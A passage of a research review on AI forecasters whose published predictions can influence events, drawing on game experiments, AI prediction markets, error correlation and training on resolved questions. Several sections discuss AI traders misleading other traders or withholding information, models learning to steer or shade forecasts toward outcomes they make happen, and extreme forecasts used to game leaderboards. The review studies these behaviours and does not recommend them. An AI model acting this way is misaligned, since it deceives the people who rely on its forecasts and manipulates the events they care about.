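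| | Half the average | Two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students' average guess | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| Target | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |

A player wins by predicting the other players' guesses, and students do not guess zero. Alekseenko and colleagues nonetheless treat guesses closer to zero as more sophisticated, and by that standard every model was more sophisticated than the students. Llama 4 Maverick guessed closest to zero, the theoretical solution, and so missed the target by the most. A forecaster that made the same mistake about depositors would expect them to react more logically than they do.

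The models adjusted to their opponents. In a two-thirds game, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.5 on average against people who score well on a test of reflective thinking, and 27.9 against people who score badly. The model may have been reasoning about its opponents, but it may also have been imitating them, because the prompt told it that it had the same skills as they did.

With only two players, neither needs to predict the other's guess. The lower number is always closer to two-thirds of the average, so zero can never lose. But against first-year economics students, the five models' average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0. The models apparently applied the reasoning for large groups and did not account for having only one opponent.

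Larger models did better in most versions. In the two-thirds game with students, Llama models with 1, 70 and 405 billion parameters guessed 53.0, 34.1 and 17.7 on average, missing the target of 24.5 by about 29, 10 and 7. However, the 3-billion model came closer than the 8-billion one. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* had models play against each other and found that they reasoned less deeply than people do. Most of the models either ignored the other players' reasoning or reasoned one step further, but their guesses moved towards zero when they played repeatedly.

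### Markets that cannot change the answer

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. The price serves as the group's forecast. If the answer is fixed before trading starts, a trader can move the price and change what other traders believe but cannot change the answer, so the response function is flat. Such markets can test a model's influence over other forecasters, but not over events.

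In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether traders can learn from one another's trades. Three traders took turns, and each had private information about three yes-or-no facts that together determined what the contract paid. An automated market maker set prices so that a trader would maximize its expected profit on the current trade by moving the price to its own estimate.

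In the version Galanis calls hard, each of three traders is given a different yes-or-no fact, and the contract pays only if all three facts are yes, which they are. The first trader's fact is yes, and the other two each have an even chance of being yes, so it sets the price at 0.25. The second trader can infer that the first fact is yes, because a no would have sent the price to zero. Its own fact is also yes, so it sets the price at 0.50. The third trader can then infer that the first two facts are yes and move the price to 1.

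In the very hard version, there is one fact about each of three traders, and the contract pays if exactly two of the facts are yes. All three are yes, so the contract is worthless, but each trader is told only the facts about the other two. The first two traders each see two yeses and set the price at 0.50. The third also sees two yeses and has to work out what the second trader would have done if the third fact were no. The first trader's price had already ruled out that the second and third facts were both no, so the second trader would have inferred that its own fact was yes. It would then have counted exactly two yeses and raised the price to 1. Since it set the price at 0.50 instead, the third fact must be yes, and the right price is zero.

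Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models in teams of three. The median market priced the correct outcome at 0.91. In the two easier versions the median was almost 1, but it fell to 0.73 in the hard version and 0.50 in the very hard one, which is no better than a coin toss. Letting traders post comments, giving them more rounds, or telling them to plan ahead made no significant difference.

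More capable teams had lower average errors, mainly because fewer of their markets ended with prices very close to the wrong answer. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the very hard one, where fewer prices ended very close to the wrong answer but more ended near 0.50. Their makers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

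Traders could profit by misleading others early and trading against them later, so their comments offer a limited test of strategic misreporting. The comments were much shorter than the traders' private explanations. Galanis interprets this as withholding information, though public comments might be short for other reasons. Traders revealed more of what they knew in their comments in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where rounds 3 and 6 were not the last. That suggests they were not following a plan to deceive.

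### When every forecaster makes the same mistake

A market can combine information only if its traders bring different information or make different mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of a model get the same question wrong. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, bet on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

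The correlation between any two copies' errors averaged 0.70. With N forecasters and an error correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters that would be equally informative is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For ten copies this is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. The market chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy working alone. That gap is within the margin of error, but adding copies did not make the market more accurate, since markets with 5 to 40 copies all performed about equally well.

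Copies of the same model make similar errors even without a market price to follow. When Begin and colleagues tested four model families without a market, copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for models from different families. Part of the cause was preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. One such step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter one. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 per cent. These figures come from questions chosen because people often get them wrong, so correlations may be lower on other questions.

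If the models' actions affect the event, correlation between them changes the outcome as well as the forecast. Suppose each of the fifteen depositors decides once, with a 40 per cent chance of withdrawing, and the bank fails if nine or more withdraw. The chance of failure is about 9.5 per cent if they decide independently and 40 per cent if they always make the same choice. If they all make the same choice 70 per cent of the time and decide independently otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.70, the chance is about 31 per cent. With 1,500 depositors and the same failure threshold of 60 per cent, a run would be almost impossible if they decided independently, but at that correlation the chance would still be 28 per cent.

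Fu and colleagues filled each bank with copies of one model, so they did not test whether a mixed group would be safer. Mixing models may not be enough to make a group safe, since bubbles formed in about half of the mixed forecasting markets in *Machine Spirits*.

Correlation can also hide a forecaster's mistakes. Suppose the newspaper's forecaster and all the depositors are copies of one model, which mistakes a harmless accounting change for a sign of trouble. The forecaster publishes a high chance of failure, the depositors make the same mistake and withdraw, and the bank fails. The forecast would be recorded as accurate, and retraining on that record would teach the next model that the accounting change was dangerous. The quiz doesn't have this problem, because a wrong answer stays wrong however many copies bet on it.

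## Forecasts that people and programs act on

In an advisory loop, a forecast can change an event only if people or programs read it and act on it. The loop therefore has four links, which an experimenter can measure separately. For the crowdfunding campaign they would be:

| Link | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The model makes a forecast | The number, and whether it changes when the model knows that donors will read it |
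| Readers adopt it | How far donors' own estimates move towards the published number |
| Readers act | How much more or less money donors give |
| The event moves | How often campaigns succeed, compared with similar ones for which the site printed nothing |

The effects multiply along the chain. Suppose raising the published forecast by 10 points raises donors' own estimates by 5 points, which brings in 4 per cent more money, and the extra money adds 2.5 points to the chance of success. The response function then has a slope of 0.25. If donors believed the forecast but had no money left to give, the slope would be zero.

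Each available study of language models covers only one or two links of the chain, so evidence on the whole chain is missing. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* and conclude that existing evaluations do not yet establish that published forecasts influence the outcomes they predict.

### Telling a model what its answer is for

Telling a model how its answer will be used may change the answer, even when the answer cannot affect the event. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) tested this with transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with investors. GPT-4o-mini used the transcripts to score the business sentiment of large American companies from −1 to 1. One prompt gave no reason for the score, while the other added that the score would later be used in a regression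 to predict the company's stock return that month.

The researchers then compared the stocks in the top fifth of scores with those in the bottom fifth. The table gives the average monthly gap in returns before and after October 2023, when the model's training data officially ends.

| Prompt | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| States the purpose | 1.55% | 2.27% |
| Does not state it | 1.07% | 2.24% |

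The extra sentence gave an advantage only for months that the training data might cover. More careful reading should have helped beyond the cutoff too, so Cao and colleagues conclude that the stated purpose led the model to draw on patterns it had learned about later returns. They found much the same with Gemini 2.5, and with GPT-4o-mini when it scored competition to help predict earnings.

In one example, GPT-5 was asked to score First Republic Bank for April 2023. When the prompt stated what the score was for, GPT-5 gave −0.55, and its written reasoning mentioned the bank's failure on 1 May. When the prompt left the purpose out, it relied on the transcript and gave 0.3. Telling GPT-4o-mini to check its own score for hindsight reduced the effect of stating the purpose by about 45 per cent.

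The scores could not have steered the prices, because the months in question were already over and the scores never reached the investors whose trades had set the prices. The study shows only the first link, and only for a score that feeds into a forecast.

Telling the model that donors will read the forecast also tells it what the forecast is for, which complicates a test for steering. A control prompt in which the site prints the forecast after the campaign has closed helps, because an effect of the stated purpose alone should appear with both prompts.

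### Whether people absorb the models' errors

A reader who doubts one model's forecast can ask another model, but this helps less if both make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models' errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average correlation of 0.77. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

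Some answers may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with near-certainty. The correlation was 0.78.

The correlation between the models' errors cannot establish that they are a single oracle with noise, as Spiro describes them, because every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict the chance of heads in a series of coin tosses, and each picks 40 or 60 per cent at random. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96, since both are too low whenever the coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails. Spiro compares the models' correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which comes from a 2014 paper and so cannot describe people's errors on these questions.

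The difference between two models' forecasts does not depend on how the outcome is scored. Spiro's figures imply that this difference had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 29 for the other two pairs. The models often gave quite different forecasts, so their common lean towards yes is better evidence of a shared mistake than the correlation is.

Spiro then looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For 179 questions that were open before and after the release, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts moved in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20.

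The community might have moved that way because news was pointing to the right answer. Once Spiro controlled for each question's eventual outcome, the models' remaining influence had a coefficient of 0.023, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). With a coefficient that size, if the models were 20 points above the community's old forecast, the community moved up about half a point more than the outcome alone would predict.

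The 95 per cent confidence interval for this null result runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are hard to reconcile with the community moving more than about 7 per cent of the way towards the models. The study could easily have missed a small effect. If the true coefficient was 0.023, the chance of detecting it was only 23 per cent. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but based on the study's standard error, an 80 per cent chance of detection would take about 1,300.

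The study also has no record of who consulted a model. The three models Spiro used did not exist in early 2023, so the analysis assumes that ChatGPT would have made similar errors then. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. The community's Brier loss was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so its members had little reason to copy one, but less experienced readers might behave differently.

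A third study compared people's average errors with those of language models across five subjects, such as health and technology. If people had absorbed the models' errors, the two patterns should have become more alike, but the correlation between them was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the early resemblance arose because the models had inherited human biases from their training data. Shared outcomes could also explain some of it, since an unusual run of questions resolving "no" in one subject makes both people and models look too optimistic. The later figure comes from only 60 questions, six of them about health, and the change between the periods was not significant (p = 0.92), so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

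Spiro's studies cover the first two links but not what anyone did with a forecast. Xu and colleagues cite some evidence of adoption from a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant was told to be overconfident. This suggests people took something useful from the assistant, although the study does not isolate what.

### Programs that read forecasts, including their own

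Programs also read public forecasts, and may adopt them more readily than Metaculus users do. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with and without access to the market price. With the price, the models' Brier losses were between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Without it, the leading commercial models' losses were 0.055 to 0.075 higher. Afifi and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the models copied the price when they could see it. Copying is sensible when the price reflects information the model lacks, but any error in the price would also spread to every model that copies it.

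A model that trades on its forecasts may mistake the effect of its own trades for new evidence. Suppose the market price is 40 per cent and the model's own evidence points to 60. It weights the two equally and forecasts 50. If its trades move the price to 50 and it repeats the calculation, it forecasts 55. Even if nothing about the event changes, further rounds of trading and forecasting raise the forecast to 57.5 and eventually to 60, by which point it no longer reflects what the other traders knew.

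Cao and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which a model's earlier answer became part of its later input. They inserted a short exchange before the prompt that gave no purpose. In the exchange, a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns, and GPT replied that they can, modestly and for a short time. The sentiment scores that followed shifted about as much as when the prompt stated the purpose. The coefficient for the extra predictive power before the cutoff was 0.71 with the exchange and 0.68 with the stated purpose, and neither had a significant effect after the cutoff. Because the exchange included both the user's question and the reply, the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The exchange was also fixed, so the model's new scores never became input.

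Learning-to-forecast markets do include this feedback, because models see past prices that their own forecasts helped to set. Outside such simulations, work on this feedback is mostly argument rather than experiment. Cao and colleagues expect that when AI agents pass their outputs to one another, each will drift towards whatever the next one rewards, but they did not test this.

### From a public number to a changed event

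The most relevant work on the last two links concerns prediction-market prices, which come from traders rather than a single model. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that a public price can coordinate people's behaviour. A donor who privately doubts a candidate may keep giving money because she does not know whether other donors share her doubts. When the price falls, all the donors see this sign of doubt at once, and each knows that the others have seen it. Nechepurenko expects donors, party officials and journalists to react most strongly, and voters less so.

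Nechepurenko measures the prices. After the American presidential debate of June 2024, Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory rose by 11.1 points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above its starting price. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it rose by 10.9 points and stayed there. Nechepurenko also proposes an index for predicting which price moves will affect behaviour. It multiplies how persistent a move is, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely the trading is spread among traders. The move after the debate scores about 0.15, and the move after the assassination attempt scores about 0.68.

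These scores are partly guesses. Nechepurenko judged one-sidedness from general descriptions and, with no figures for how widely trading was spread, assumed a moderate level for every event. The paper also has no data on donations or news coverage to compare with the index, so its account of how people respond is an argument, and Nechepurenko says the size of the effect remains an open question.

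The same price can also push people in opposite directions. On the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, betting markets gave Remain about a 75 per cent chance of winning, and Leave won. Remain's supporters may have grown complacent, but a 75 per cent forecast is wrong one time in four anyway. To tell complacency from chance, a researcher would need something that shifted the price without changing anything else about the campaign.

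In capital markets, a forecast can seem self-fulfilling at first and later prove self-defeating. Suppose a famous investor predicts poor returns from private equity firms, which buy companies that do not trade on a stock exchange. Other investors believe her and withdraw their money, so the value of these firms falls and she looks right. But the firms can now afford only their best prospects. With all their money, they would have bought four companies returning 12, 10, 6 and 4 per cent, an average of 8 per cent. With half the money, they buy only the first two and average 11 per cent. Nobody has measured this sequence for a real forecaster, but the example shows why an experimenter has to decide in advance what to measure and when. The same forecast can lower the firms' value and raise their average return.

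### What current forecasters learn from

Developers train forecasting models mostly on questions that have already resolved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 such questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open, gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability. The reward was the negative Brier loss. After training that also included 100,000 computer-generated questions, and with seven answers combined into each forecast, the model had a Brier loss of 0.190 on later questions, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

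Afifi and colleagues trained a model to do its own web searches, using 2,113 resolved questions and hiding the market price. On 265 later questions its loss was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. They present this as beating the leading models, but the gap is tiny and always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. (The test was hard, because they had left out questions that the market considered nearly settled.)

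In both projects, the outcome was fixed before the model made its forecast, so the response function is flat and a proper scoring rule works as intended. Two equally accurate models earn the same reward, even if one of them would steer events if it could. Training on resolved questions therefore doesn't reward steering or reveal which models would do it. The same is true of the trading test that Turtel and colleagues ran, because the model placed hypothetical one-share bets at past prices, which the bets could not move.

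Flat response functions help identify other causes of exaggerated forecasts, such as GRPO's division by the spread of scores. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO, 39 per cent of its forecasts were within 10 points of 0 or 100. Without the division, this fell to 8 per cent. Shading cannot explain the difference, because the forecasts could not affect the events.

Other people's forecasts can still have affected the outcomes of resolved questions. Suppose the crowdfunding site printed 40 per cent for every past campaign, and 40 per cent of them succeeded. A model trained on these results will learn to answer 40, the fixed point, without learning anything about how donors respond. If the site had always printed 30, 37.5 per cent would have succeeded, and the model would learn to answer 37.5. Polymarket's prices were public while its questions were open, so they may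 have influenced the outcomes in its records.

The usual tests have the same limitation, along with others. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal test as asking about unresolved events, waiting, and then scoring the answers. This can take years, so researchers usually backtest by asking a model about past events as if they were still in the future.

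A backtest can leak the answer in several ways. Suppose a question from 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because backtests use questions that have already resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found similar flaws in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10 per cent in another. Search engines can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Leaks would also spoil a test for influence, since a model with access to the result would not need to predict how readers will respond to the forecast.

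A leaderboard can also reward gambling. Suppose every question in a benchmark depends on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50 per cent to every question and has a loss of 0.25. A forecaster that gives one side a 100 per cent chance has a loss of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, but it comes first half the time. Extreme forecasts on a competitive benchmark may therefore be a strategy for ranking first, even when the forecaster cannot affect the election.

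### Training on events that a forecast can move

Moving from resolved to live questions would create an incentive to influence events only if readers saw the forecasts in time to act on them. If developers keep the forecasts private until the events are over, the forecasts cannot change the outcomes, so the response function stays flat.

How soon a model could learn to exploit this depends on the events it forecasts. A training set of 2,113 questions, the size Afifi and colleagues used, would be large enough to teach a preference for predictable outcomes in cases like the charging plug, but far too small to teach shading in cases like the campaign. If readers can affect only one event in a hundred, such a set contains about 21 useful questions, too few to teach either.

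The training algorithm could remove part of the incentive. GRPO compares a group of answers, but the site can publish only one of them, so every answer is scored on the outcome that the published one helped to produce. Suppose four answers give the plug a 20 per cent chance and four give it 95, and the site prints one at random. If it prints 95, the answers of 95 have an expected loss 0.5625 lower than the others. If it prints 20, the answers of 20 have the lower expected loss, by the same amount. Neither forecast gains on average, although 95 has a lower loss when published than 20 does. The comparison cancels the benefit of a predictable event, much as Hudson's joint score does. If most of the answers were 95, however, the site would print 95 more often and training would reinforce it.

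Turtel and colleagues also used ReMax, which compares each reward with a learned baseline instead of the group's average. That comparison may not cancel the benefit, so a model trained this way on published forecasts could come to favour 95. These predictions come from arithmetic, and testing them would require training a model on events that respond to its forecasts.

Training on live questions could also weaken useful warnings. Suppose an outbreak has a 70 per cent chance if a health agency publishes nothing, and each 10 points in the published forecast lowers that chance by 5 points because people take precautions. A forecast of 70 per cent cuts the chance to 35 per cent, so it looks far too high afterwards. Retraining on the results would bring the forecast down to the fixed point, about 47 per cent, and rewarding the model for its score would lead to almost the same number. The forecasts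 would become more accurate, but the chance of an outbreak would rise from 35 to about 47 per cent.

Developers who trained this way could measure the effect on events by withholding a random half of the forecasts from readers. If about 40 per cent of the events normally happen, detecting an average change of 5 percentage points would take about 1,500 questions in each half. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out, so the developers should say beforehand which events they expect the forecasts to make more likely and which less likely. They could also ask readers for their own estimates and record what readers do, to measure how the forecasts affect beliefs and actions.
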